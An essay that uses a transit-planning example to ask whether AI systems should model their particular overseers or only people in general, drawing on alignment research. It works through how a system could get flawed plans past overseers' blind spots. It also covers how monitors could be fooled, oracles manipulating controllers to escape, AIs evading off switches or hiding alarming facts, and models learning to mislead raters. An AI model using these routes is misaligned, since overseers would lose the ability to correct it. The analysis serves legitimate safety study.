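# Models of Particular Overseers and General Knowledge of Human Behavior in AI Systems

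## Knowing people in general and knowing one's overseers

An AI system that does useful work for people usually has some information about them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing harm, disagree about how much it should have, because a system that can predict people is also better able to manipulate them. Some have proposed building powerful systems that know very little about human beings. A narrower proposal would allow a system general knowledge of people but not a detailed model of the people or programs that supervise it. Judging the narrower proposal requires knowing where general knowledge ends and knowledge of a supervisor begins.

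### What a transit designer might know

Suppose a city asks an AI system to design the routes, stations, timetables and fares of its transit network. An official in the transport department reads each plan and either approves it or sends it back. The system might know any of the following, listed from most general to most particular.

1. Human physiology: how fast people walk, and how hard a tram can brake before standing passengers fall over.
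2. Population statistics: where people live and work, when they travel, how many of them use wheelchairs.
3. Common psychology: most people mind ten minutes of waiting more than ten minutes of riding, and most readers trust a report more if it opens with a confident summary.
4. Types of people: students, tourists, night-shift nurses, and also transport officials as a profession.
5. One individual: a resident who has written to the city eleven times about tram noise.
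6. The official who approves the plans: someone who took the blame for an over-budget bridge and now distrusts anything with a tunnel in it.
7. How that official checks plans: by recomputing the cost tables, never opening the ridership forecast, and reading less closely in the week before the council meets.

A human planner would want the physiology, the statistics and much of the psychology before starting to draw the map. Knowledge of the official's checking habits is much less relevant to moving passengers. Its most obvious use is getting plans approved, though a well-behaved system could also use it to put a plan's weak points where the official will find them.

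A *human model* is any internal representation that a system can use to predict what people think, feel or do. Every entry on the list can supply one, even the walking speeds. A system "knows" something about people if it has such a representation, whether or not it has understanding or awareness. An *overseer* is a person or program that judges, corrects, approves or can shut down an AI system. The official is an overseer, and so is a script that rejects every plan above a certain cost. A passenger who asks the finished system about the next bus is only a user, unless the passenger's rating of the answer is used to train the system.

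*General knowledge of people* is knowledge about humans or large groups that is not tied to any individual. An *overseer model* is a representation detailed enough to predict how a particular overseer will judge or react. A file on the resident with the noise complaints may well be objectionable, but it is neither of these, because it describes an individual who cannot approve the plan or switch the system off.

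General knowledge of human behavior can turn gradually into knowledge of a particular overseer. Knowing what transport officials tend to overlook is general knowledge, but if the group is narrowed to officials who work in a city of a certain size and once took the blame for a bridge, it is in practice knowledge of one person. A system can get from the profession to the individual by adding conditions one at a time, and no single condition appears to mark the change.

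The list also mixes up how detailed a model is with whom it is about. More detailed models tend to be about more specific people, but they need not be. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of an invented commuter would be extremely detailed but would not represent any real person. A note that the official has never approved a tunnel is very crude, yet it predicts the official's verdict on tunnel plans, probably better than a psychology textbook would. By the definition above, that note is already the start of an overseer model. Limiting how detailed a model can be therefore does not limit whom it can be about, or vice versa.

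An overseer's *identity* is likewise distinct from their *profile*. The identity is who the person is, and the profile is how they tend to judge, which a system can learn without a name. Suppose the city hides the official behind an anonymous account, and the system submits forty drafts. The official rejects all nine drafts with tunnels but never objects to errors in the ridership forecast. The system now has a working profile of the official, though it still can't identify them. Conversely, a system might have the official's name, job title and photograph but be unable to predict their response to a tunnel. Because predicting judgments depends on the profile, deleting names from a system's data limits its predictions less than it appears to.

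### Why keep human models out at all

The transit example comes from Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the main statement of the case for caution. They give several reasons, two of which bear directly on overseers. The more obvious one is manipulation. A system with a psychological model that shows what mistakes people are likely to make can more easily hide activity from them, break into systems they think are secure, or persuade them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that modeling humans is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a fairly small error in building a system that models humans could produce one that manipulates them. The other reason concerns systems that nobody would call manipulative. What people approve of after a limited look differs from what they would want on reflection, and a system with a good model of approval can fit its output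 to what they will approve. The transit plan then comes with persuasive metrics and arguments, and the official's approval is weaker evidence that the trains will run well.

Kumar and Garrabrant treat human modeling as a nearly all-or-nothing choice. They reason that if modeling humans is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, so designers should decide early. They acknowledge that leaving out human models has drawbacks, since it is hard to say what one wants from a system in any complicated domain without relying on the system to work out what people mean. A transit network, for example, is for human passengers, so even stating the task probably brings in some modeling of humans. They add that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them.

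They also expected that an AI trained in an artificially generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained their most capable general systems largely on human text, so those systems already have human models. Developers still have to decide which human models the systems should have and how good those models should be, which calls for a graded rule rather than an all-or-nothing one.

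### The behaviorist genie

By the end of 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had sketched what seems to be the earliest clear version of a graded rule. It appeared on Arbital, a wiki that carried much of his writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out a series of limited orders and "sovereign" for one that pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists three notable kinds of genie: oracles, which only answer questions; systems whose algorithms stay mostly known and mostly fixed; and behaviorist genies.

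Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines a behaviorist genie as an AI whose designers have kept it from modeling minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, in whose heyday, according to Arbital, scientists lost standing for talking about what went on inside people's heads. The genie can still model physical objects and technology without limit. An AI transit designer built this way might be allowed to model a passenger as someone who walks at a certain speed and takes the quicker of two routes. It could run a million such passengers through a proposed network, and even predict the official's own commute, but it could not model what the official believes about the plan.

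Yudkowsky had five aims in mind for the restriction, and only one of them concerns overseers:

- to avoid "mindcrime" in modeling humans, that is, harm to models of people so detailed that they are themselves conscious or count as persons;
- to avoid the same harm in the AI's other internal processes;
- to keep the AI from modeling distant superintelligences or alien civilizations, since a detailed enough model of a hostile mind might bring that mind's influence into the system;
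- to make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself;
- to avoid manipulation of the programmers.

The last aim rests on an argument about incentives that does not assume the system is malicious. Yudkowsky observes in *User manipulation* that if any step toward an AI's goal depends on its programmers or users, the AI by default has a reason to influence them, as well as everything else the goal depends on. This holds even for a genie that reliably takes instructions, because it will forecast more success when its instructions are easier. For example, a transit-planning system that scores itself on completed plans would do better if the city asked for two bus lines instead of a metro, and it might be able to persuade the city to ask for them.

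The two scales distinguish these aims. Mindcrime depends on how detailed a model is, not on whom it is about, so a conscious simulation of an invented commuter would be as bad as one of the official. A cap on detail suits that worry. It is less suited to preventing manipulation of the programmers, because it would rule out a deep general psychology that may have little to do with them and, depending on what the whitelist contains, might allow the crude note about tunnels. Someone who cares only about the programmers would want to restrict the model's subject first and its detail second. Yudkowsky's list does leave room for treating programmers differently from other people, but the possible exception would loosen the limit, allowing a somewhat richer model of their intentions than of anyone else's.

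Yudkowsky acknowledged that building the genie would leave most of the other safety work undone, including corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown. A ban on understanding minds would also rule out several obvious ways of teaching the AI what people value. The designers would need a reliable way to detect whenever the system was modeling a human or something that humans partly affect, which in a city is nearly everything. As a fallback, human monitors could approve each new subject the system proposes to model, but this would be a great deal of work if it proposed a new human-related subject every second, as in Arbital's example.

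Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the page that the idea was too improbable to spend time on while more urgent problems remained. He said it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that its makers could more or less control until it started thinking about people, and said such a system would have something deeply wrong with it that would cause trouble one way or another. The first objection is much weaker against a rule about overseers alone, since the transit system would keep everything it knows about passengers. The second still applies fully, because if a system would turn on its overseers once it had a good model of them, lacking that model prevents the harm but the designers have not fixed its cause.

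The genie is one case of a more general idea. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes an AI that does not model some chosen part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way that gives up some accuracy. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that predicts the rest of the world very well but does not model what is in your basement or try to find out. Because facts are connected, a system under pressure to predict everything else may build something that is technically not a model of the basement but serves the same function. In the transit example, a system with no representation of any official could still learn to predict which plans the city goes on to build, and those predictions would implicitly reflect the official's dislike of tunnels. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that would survive an AI's reflection on its own design. Yudkowsky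 also thought that a partial exclusion might be good enough in practice, because most real reasons for an exclusion do not require perfect ignorance of one thing and perfect knowledge of everything else.

### The narrower rule

This rule borrows the behaviorist genie's graded approach but changes what is restricted. An AI system may know about human bodies, populations and common psychology, but it may not have or form a model of any particular overseer detailed enough to predict how that overseer will judge or react.

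People disagree about where the danger lies, and so about whether this rule is useful. Some think the danger lies mainly in models of the overseers, because a system that can predict its judges can satisfy them without doing the work well. Without that ability, it would have to do the work. Others think general knowledge of people is dangerous enough by itself, because overseers share most human weaknesses, and a system can exploit these without knowing anything about the particular overseer. A third view is that a system should know its overseers well. Christiano argued against Yudkowsky in a discussion on Arbital that a system can hardly carry out someone's instructions without being able to predict what that person would want and what they would count as harm.

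## The case that the danger lies in models of the overseers

No author seems to have defended the narrower rule at length. The closest is a remark in Arbital's article on the behaviorist genie, about a version that may model only subjects on a list approved by human monitors. If the system never got around the list, the article says, just leaving off strategies for manipulating programmers, along with distant superintelligences, "might get most of the job done". The article doesn't argue for this claim. A defender of the rule has to rely on arguments made for other purposes, the best of which is about audits.

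### What an approval is worth

In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, the designers of an AI system aren't sure that it is safe, so they test it in isolation before using it on the real city. They run it on fake city data, and then on more outlandish fake data to see how it handles unfamiliar situations. Its plans look reasonable, and the designers must decide whether to go ahead.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether approval is good evidence of a good plan depends a good deal on whether the system models people. If the system knows only about transit, it can win approval mainly by designing good transit, so approval is decent evidence of a good plan. If it also models people, it can also win approval with a bad plan that looks good. They expect people to be fooled to the extent that such a plan is easier to produce than a good one.

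They describe the loss as a loss of independence. They say human modeling raises the *mutual information* between the system's outputs and the human judgment that audits them, which means that knowing one reveals more about the other. They compare this to an exam, where scores measure students' knowledge fairly well if the students studied the material. If they studied past papers instead, the scores measure how well they pass exams, and the higher the score, the less it reveals about their knowledge of the subject.

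The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system produces 1,000 plans, 200 good and 800 bad, and the official passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. That makes 180 good plans and 80 bad ones, so an approved plan is good 69% of the time. Now suppose the system tailors its bad plans to this particular official, putting the errors in the ridership forecast and keeping the cost tables clean, so that 80% of the bad plans pass. The official approves the same 180 good plans but also 640 bad ones, and an approved plan is good only 22% of the time. A plan picked at random would be good 20% of the time, so the official's approval is now almost useless to the city as a sign that a plan is good.

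The official is no more careless than before, but the approval rate has risen from 26% to 82%. This probably looks to the rest of the department as if the system is getting better at its job.

But Kumar and Garrabrant meant their argument to apply to human models of every kind, and the calculation doesn't show how much of the damage comes from knowing this official. Suppose general psychology alone (such as putting a confident summary at the front and the awkward figure in an appendix) gets 30% of bad plans through. An approved plan is then good 43% of the time, and knowing the official lowers that to 22%. That would be a strong reason to withhold an overseer model. But if general psychology gets 70% of bad plans through, an approved plan is good only 24% of the time even without the overseer model, so withholding it raises the figure by only two percentage points. The audit argument therefore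 supports the narrower rule well only if knowledge of the individual auditor adds a lot to what a system can do with knowledge of people in general.

Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that a system with no human model can end up fitted to its auditors. When designers spot a flaw in a plan, they probably reject it, debug the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favors versions of the system whose flaws the designers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization and consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, where the fitting happens directly and more often. It is still awkward for the narrower rule, because debugging selects for flaws that these particular designers overlook, even if no part of the system represents them. An auditor who took no part in the debugging would partly remedy this.

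Some evidence suggests that training on human judgments can have this effect. *Observation Interference* (2024), a game-theoretic study of AI assistants, cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that training on human feedback can produce "deceptive inflating" when the humans see only part of what is happening. It also cites experiments by two other groups as evidence that optimizing for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. People whose ratings train a model are overseers, so this evidence is more relevant than most research on persuasion. But a model could learn to mislead a pool of raters without being able to tell them apart, so these results are compatible with either view of where the danger lies.

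### Who can undo a mistake

Misleading overseers also does more harm than misleading other people, because overseers can correct the system's other errors. Suppose the transit system makes 50 serious mistakes a year and its overseers catch 45 of them. A passenger misled about a timetable has to wait, but if the system misleads its overseers, the 45 mistakes they would have caught go uncorrected as well. The overseers are also the people who could retrain the system or switch it off, so the next year's mistakes would probably go uncorrected too.

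A system can have a reason to interfere with correction without being hostile to the people correcting it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI with the goal of improving itself, which by default gives it the further goal that its programmers not interfere. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, similarly observes that many different goals would give an AI a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve them once it has been shut down. The paper adds that earlier theoretical work on shutdown assumed that humans have all the information the AI has. Real overseers have limited information, and the AI might have far more in many of the settings where shutdown matters most.

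This suggests that a system could defeat an off switch without disabling it. The person holding the switch has to know when to use it, and a system that could predict what would alarm that person could keep such things out of the reports. A system might hide information even if its goals don't conflict with the person's. *Observation Interference* is mainly about whether an assistant that fully shares a human's goals might still obstruct the human's view of what is happening, for the human's benefit.

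The literature on question-answering oracles is also largely about the people in charge. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyzes ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that even such a narrow system presents considerable challenges. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains why these challenges remain even if the oracle is perfectly contained. Somebody still reads its answers, and a capable enough oracle might talk its controllers into giving it more control, perhaps by feigning benevolence or by blackmail or bribery. The paper deliberately assumes the worst case, an oracle whose main goal is to escape and that has at least one possible answer that would eventually get it released.

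Their two remedies leave the oracle's knowledge of its controllers untouched. The first, the *counterfactual oracle*, removes the motive to influence them:

1. The operators ask for a number that the world will later reveal, such as how many people will ride the number 4 bus next March.
2. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
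3. The rest of the time the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as *R* = *I*·*S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true figure, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a scoring rule whose expected value is highest when the answer is the oracle's honest expectation of *F*. The oracle therefore does best by giving the value it expects *F* to have if nobody ever reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. Even an oracle with the official's complete biography would have no reason to use it, so long as the automatic scorer cannot itself be manipulated.

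This works only for a limited class of questions, so it does not make the narrower rule unnecessary. Armstrong and O'Rourke require a question that an automatic system can score afterward, and the oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody heard it. They demonstrated the second limit with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 if the network announced a 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for those that people saw. For a whole transit plan, scoring is the bigger problem, because to score the plan after an erasure, the city would have to build the metro without anyone having seen the plan.

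The other remedy, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, may choose only from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. It could tell the city which of eight routes to build first but couldn't write the persuasive report. Armstrong and O'Rourke set conditions for this design too. The oracle must maximize only the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it might give a series of harmless answers that are dangerous in combination. Two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer might also produce a dangerous combination, unless the operators can settle the first oracle's reward before they run the second.

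Armstrong and O'Rourke also think that a low-bandwidth oracle could handle many subtle questions, including ones where the operators will only know a good answer when they see it, if the oracle knows enough about the operators and how they will react. This view is close to the opposite of the narrower rule, and it suggests that an overseer model is less worrying, and possibly quite useful, in a system that has little room to act on it. The rule makes most sense for long, open-ended jobs whose results a person has to read and judge. Much valuable work is of this kind, including most of what a transit planner does.

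Much is at stake when a system misleads its overseers, because they have the power to correct errors, but this doesn't mean the system has to know them individually to mislead them. If the official falls for a confident summary that would have fooled almost any reader, the metro is just as badly designed as if the system had tailored the summary to that official.

### Personal and shared blind spots

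How much a system gains from knowing its overseers depends on whether those overseers overlook different things. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a plan can have any of 100 kinds of flaw, and that each overseer has a 10% chance of being blind to each kind, independently across kinds and overseers. A plan needs every overseer's approval. The system is under some pressure to get a flawed plan approved, perhaps because flawed plans take less work to produce.

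A system with only general knowledge of people knows that everyone has blind spots but not which ones these overseers have, so it can only guess which kind of flaw they will miss. A system with a model of each overseer can check every kind for one that the whole panel misses. Suppose there are 100 kinds of flaw, and each of three overseers independently has a 10% chance of missing any given kind. The chance that all three miss a given kind is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and the chance that there is at least one kind that all three miss is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

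| Overseers on the panel | Chance of getting a flaw through with general knowledge only | Chance with a model of each overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% |

Institutions that worry about one person's mistakes usually add a second person. This works very well against the system with only general knowledge, because each new overseer cuts its chance of success by a factor of ten. It works less well against the system that knows its overseers, whose chance of success falls only from near certainty to 63% when a second overseer is added. Knowing the overseers makes success ten times as likely with one overseer and about 95 times as likely with three.

 

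If real overseers were like this, the rule would be well worth having.

Models of the overseers reduce the number of attempts a system needs. A system without them would eventually do exactly as well if it could keep submitting plans, each with a different flaw, and suffer no penalty for being caught. Against a single overseer, it would need about ten tries on average. So the rule protects a city only if failed attempts are limited or penalized.

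Suppose there are also five kinds of flaw that every human overseer misses. If general psychology is enough to identify one of them, a system with no overseer model can get a flawed plan past any number of overseers, and a model of each overseer would add nothing. Even a system that knew no psychology and picked at random from the 105 kinds would get past a panel of three about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% without the five shared kinds. The case for the narrower rule therefore depends on how many blind spots are specific to individual overseers.

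On many panels, the overseers' blind spots probably overlap in part. Three officials who trained in the same department, for example, may all have learned to trust the same forecasting method. If their blind spots were identical, the panel would be no better than a single overseer, and a system could learn about all three by studying one. Overseers with different backgrounds would bring the panel closer to the independence that the table assumes.

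A defender of the rule can reply that shared blind spots are easier to fix. If everyone misses the same five kinds of flaw, researchers can discover them by studying almost anyone, and the city can write a program that checks for them. Most of the remaining blind spots would then be personal. The city can also replace an overseer, which makes the system's model of that person nearly worthless, while its general knowledge of human psychology would still apply to the new overseer.

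Christiano draws a similar contrast in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information* (2021). He is concerned that an AI might learn to predict what a human would say because that is easier than answering honestly. He considers making honesty the easier option by hiding facts about people or about the training process. He distrusts this idea because it depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system, and because anything humans have made reveals something about how they think. He is more hopeful about adding further machine-learning systems to the training process, so that it becomes too complex for the AI to reason about easily. He compares this to hiding a cryptographic key rather than the details of the protocol.

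Christiano's key was made of other AI systems, but the analogy also fits human officials fairly well. General psychology is like the protocol, which anyone can look up, while one official's habits are more like a key, which the city can change quickly. But those habits make a weak key. In the example, a full list of one overseer's blind spots contains about 47 bits of information, and each approval or rejection reveals at most one bit. The system needs only one flaw that the overseer misses, which takes about ten tries to find, whereas ten wrong guesses at a good cryptographic key reveal almost nothing. The narrower rule also does little to prevent the failure that originally worried Christiano, because an AI doesn't need a model of its overseer to answer with whatever people in general would say.

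A developer could estimate how many blind spots are particular to individual overseers by planting known flaws in plans and having ten overseers check the plans separately. If each overseer independently had a 10% chance of missing a given flaw, all ten would miss it about once in ten billion times. A planted flaw that gets past all ten therefore almost certainly falls in a blind spot that overseers tend to share.

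## The case that general knowledge of people is dangerous enough

If most planted flaws that fool one overseer also fool the other nine, a rule about individual overseers does little to protect the city. Human overseers have the usual human weaknesses, and a system's general knowledge of people already covers those.

Suppose the official in the transport department retires, and the city appoints an outsider the system has never encountered. The newcomer will probably read the opening summary more closely than the appendices and be reluctant to reject a plan after asking for three rounds of changes to it. The system could exploit both tendencies without knowing anything specific about the newcomer. It could also submit its preferred plan alongside two absurd ones to make it look reasonable. Some of these tricks will fail on this person, but the system doesn't need all of them to work. Language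 models pick up this general knowledge of people by default, because predicting what people write includes predicting their mistakes.

On this view, the narrower rule still allows dangerous knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant don't discuss such a rule in *Thoughts on Human Models*, but they worry about general knowledge. They want to keep systems from having a good psychological model of humans, and they don't ask whether it covers anyone in particular.

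### A short distance from manipulation

Their claim that modeling people is close to manipulating them "in design space" is about the effects of bugs. Design space is like a map of every possible version of a system, with the intended design at the center and versions with worse bugs farther away. Developers aim for the center but land near it, because they have misunderstood something or made a programming error, so they want everything near the center to be safe. If the intended system models people well, nearby versions include some that use the same models to manipulate people. If it knows only about track and trains, some nearby versions will design terrible metros, but few will be good at persuading the city to build them.

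One reader of the essay thought this sounded like magical thinking. The reader imagined a data scientist training a simple statistical model to predict which crimes a police department will solve, so that detectives can focus on them. Surely, the reader argued, nobody would cancel the project because the model was too close to one that plans the perfect crime. This is a good objection when a model only produces a probability, since it would take far more than a bug to turn it into one that plans crimes. It is weaker against a system that already makes plans, writes reports and learns from approval, because a bug would only have to change what the system uses its knowledge of people for.

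Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a system whose objective has the wrong sign, so that it pursues the opposite of what its designers wanted. They would rather this happened to a system that solves puzzles than to one whose objective refers to human preferences. OpenAI had such an accident while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for departing from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

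The output was so bad because the reward contained accurate information about what people dislike. The raters all had the same instructions, so the model didn't need to distinguish between them, and a rule against modeling particular overseers would not have helped.

Accidents like this help explain why Kumar and Garrabrant treat human modeling as a yes-or-no choice. A system with no knowledge of human preferences can still do enormous harm, but mostly as a side effect. One that understands people fairly well but has slightly wrong goals can harm them more directly, because its goals concern them. In a standard thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill everyone for the raw materials, whereas an AI whose goal resembles human happiness might keep people alive in a condition they would find horrible. If near misses are the worst outcomes, the narrower rule is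 a bad compromise, because it leaves a system with partial knowledge of people.

Near misses may not be the worst outcomes, though. Another reader pointed out that the paperclip system would readily threaten to cause suffering to get its way, whereas a near miss might retain some compassion. And even if a partial model of humans is worse than either a full one or none, a developer who has already trained a system on human text would have to start again to build one without human models. This is why Kumar and Garrabrant wanted developers to decide early. They noted that most concrete safety proposals of the time, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, included human modeling in their basic setup. Some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the human.

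### What an inspector can tell apart

Garrabrant later decided that the essay had left out his main reason, which he explained in a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He still thought that a system that models people might turn into one that manipulates them, but his main concern was now that it is hard for people inspecting a system to tell which kind it is.

He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is having superintelligent thoughts about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system is modeling a person to manipulate them or for a legitimate purpose. In physics, tricking the judge is very different from solving the problem, so it should stand out. In work that involves people, the two activities overlap. To explain a metro plan clearly to an official, a system has to predict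 what the official will misunderstand, and it needs the same prediction to mislead them.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a monitor examines a million of a system's thoughts, of which 100 are manipulative, and it catches 90 of those. If manipulation looks so much like honest work that the monitor also flags 5% of the innocent thoughts, it raises about 50,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 560 is real. Now suppose the system is meant to think only about physics, so that any thought about a person is grounds for an alarm. If 100 of the million thoughts are about people, and the monitor again catches 90 but mistakes a thought about physics for one about people only once in 100,000, it raises about ten false alarms and 90 real ones. The results differ only because the monitor's false-alarm rate does, so Garrabrant's argument depends on his guess that a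 thought's subject is much easier to recognize than its purpose.

He argues that developers only need a boundary that keeps out all the bad behavior and leaves enough good behavior inside to be worth having. He doesn't claim that all reasoning about people is dangerous. A ban on thinking about people excludes a huge amount of harmless thought, but he considers this acceptable if the AI can still design better transistors or brain scanners.

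The narrower rule permits far more good behavior, but it also permits some of the bad behavior. An AI system working on transit could think about passengers and readers all day. It would be allowed to consider that readers trust a confident summary, whether it used that knowledge to write a clear report or to distract from a bad ridership forecast.

A defender of the rule could partly answer that the monitor would only have to notice when the system was thinking about its overseer, not judge the purpose of the thought. This is a question about subject matter, which Garrabrant thinks people might learn to answer. It is probably harder than telling whether a thought is about physics, because thoughts about officials in general can gradually narrow into thoughts about a particular one. But it could still be easier than detecting manipulation. The answer doesn't address manipulation that uses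 only general psychology, which even a perfect detector of overseer models would miss.

Garrabrant's own boundary may not exclude enough either. An audience member suggested that a system that understood agents, meaning things that pursue goals, might attack whoever was running it even if it didn't know they were human. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general was "already scary", though less so than thinking about humans. He also worried that a system might be unable to do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. Shah thought that anyone taking this approach would probably have to exclude general reasoning about agents as well.

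### How much a task needs to know about people

Shah accepts that human modeling makes a system harder to oversee, but he thinks that treating it as all or nothing leads to too many mistakes. He proposes a scale from 0 to 10 instead. He argues that a system's position on the scale depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people supply its training feedback. Physics and engineering are near the bottom, and sales and marketing are near the top. He wants developers to favor tasks near the bottom. Running a transit network involves tasks all along the scale, from calculating braking distances to writing a leaflet that explains to residents why their bus route is being cut.

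During the conversation, Shah conceded that feedback gives a system a lot of information about people when they judge how it reached its results, as he and Garrabrant both think they should. Feedback on the results alone can be fairly independent of the people giving it. Shah estimated, with numbers he said he was making up, that judging the process as well might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but increase it by only about 1% in a marketing system.

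If those numbers are roughly right, the narrower rule against overseer models may have the most effect on systems whose knowledge of people is already the least worrying. About nine-tenths of what the physics system learns about people would come from its overseers. Some of that would be about how people reason in general, but the rule could still remove much of the little the system knows. The marketing system would learn nearly everything it knows about people from its task, and the rule would leave almost all of that in place.

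Shah objects to a total ban mainly because it makes systems less useful. In a written reply to the essay, he measured information about what people want in bits. Each bit rules out half of the many ways a system could behave, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand. The most useful systems will have the most bits. But a system with that much information about what people want understands people very well, whether or not its designers gave it anything they would call a human model.

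Other readers doubted that a ban could be complete even in principle. Even a measure of an AI's side effects, which seems independent of people, requires someone to decide which differences between two states of the world to ignore, and they usually decide by what people care about. The reader who gave this example suggested that perhaps only quantum field theory is free of human influence. The same reader warned that pushing hard to reduce human modeling might produce systems that do less of it, but in implicit forms that are harder to understand. This would be a serious problem for Garrabrant, whose argument depends on being able to look inside the systems.

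The natural reply is that independence from people is only a way to avoid particular dangers, so a definition of "human model" that rules out everything except fundamental physics is the wrong definition. This seems right to me from an engineering standpoint, but accepting it gives up much of the ban's advantage over the narrower rule.

If some AI influence over people is acceptable, someone has to decide how much and what kind, and that limit is no easier to set than a limit on modeling particular overseers.

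A ban also creates dangers. A system that can't learn to reason from people has to learn some other way, perhaps through a long trial-and-error search resembling evolution, and Garrabrant concedes that its reasoning might be alien and hard to understand. Shah thinks ignorance of people would give reasonable protection in a system somewhat smarter than humans, but he is more afraid of much smarter systems. A system seeking more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, where it could learn about people very quickly and then act against them. The same worry applies to a system that starts out ignorant only of its overseers.

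Garrabrant thought the two approaches carried different kinds of risk and that researchers should work on both. He didn't claim to know which was riskier. Shah would put the effort into better oversight, which he considered more than a hundred times as likely to work.

### Risks that do not depend on who is modeled

Some of the dangers in Kumar and Garrabrant's essay don't involve deceiving anyone. One is mindcrime, the possible harm to conscious simulations of people, which also worried Yudkowsky. If the transit system tests its plans on a million simulated passengers, those passengers might suffer even if a rule prevents the system from modeling the official.

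Arbital describes one tool for preventing this, a "nonperson predicate", which is a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test would have to cover every model the system might consider and have no loopholes, yet still pass enough harmless computations for the system to do its work. Shah is less worried about mindcrime because people who succeed in aligning AI would presumably stop it fairly quickly. The harm might then be brief, but a fast computer could still fit a great deal of suffering into a short time.

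The other danger is that a model of a person might contain something that pursues goals of its own. A program that accurately predicts a chess champion's moves has to be good at finding strong moves, so it is in some sense a chess player. In the same way, a system that predicts people who plan may contain a planner, whose goals might not be the ones the designers intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling makes this only slightly more likely, and Shah agrees that the chance of it mattering is small. The risk doesn't depend on whether the person is an overseer, since a detailed model of a commuter working out how to avoid paying the fare could also contain a planner.

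## The case that a system should know its overseers well

Overseers often give short, vague instructions, and a system that knows nothing about a particular overseer can only assume they mean what most people would mean. Suppose the transport official sends a plan back with the note "take another look at the budget." Some officials write this only when a plan costs too much, while others use it to politely refuse anything they dislike.

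Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system initially thinks the official is equally likely to object to the cost or to something else. A literal official writes the note 80% of the time when the objection is the cost and 10% of the time otherwise, so the note should make the system 89% sure that the objection is the cost. A polite official writes it 80% of the time whatever the objection, so the system should stay at 50%. If the system knows only that half of all officials are literal and half are polite, it will be 64% sure, which is too low for the literal official and too high for the polite one. It will probably cut costs for both, even though the polite official objects to something else half the time.

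After a few more notes, the system could work out which kind of official it is dealing with, but that would mean forming the model that the narrower rule forbids. Christiano objected to Yudkowsky that a system can hardly carry out instructions without predicting what the person giving them would want. His objection applies here even if the system is perfectly honest.

### How much of the missing information is about the overseer

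In his reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Shah argues that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of ways a system could behave, so any missing bit leaves twice as many possibilities. He counts bits so broadly that even a mild preference for plans with little impact on the world supplies a few. The system also has to interpret its bits correctly and not treat a little information about what people want as a complete answer. Shah worries that a limit on impact strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that never does anything.

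*AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of AI assistants that have to work out a person's goal, used an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. If they are all equally likely, picking out one takes about 1,329 bits of information. If general knowledge of people supplied 1,300 of those bits, the missing 29 would be only about 2% of the total, but they would leave more than 500 million goals to choose from.

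Counting goals may overstate the problem, because it ignores how much the goals differ. Many of the 500 million might describe the same transit network with different seat covers. General knowledge, such as the fact that people don't want to be crushed by a tram, probably supplies most of the bits that prevent disasters.

Much of the remaining information in the transit example isn't about the official either. The council decides how much the city will pay to shorten the average wait by a minute, and the system can read the answer in the council's published plans. What the official meant by "take another look at the budget" is about the official, and so is the official's habit of never opening the ridership forecast. But that habit isn't something anyone wants, so on Shah's count, knowing about it is worth nothing unless the system needs it to interpret something else.

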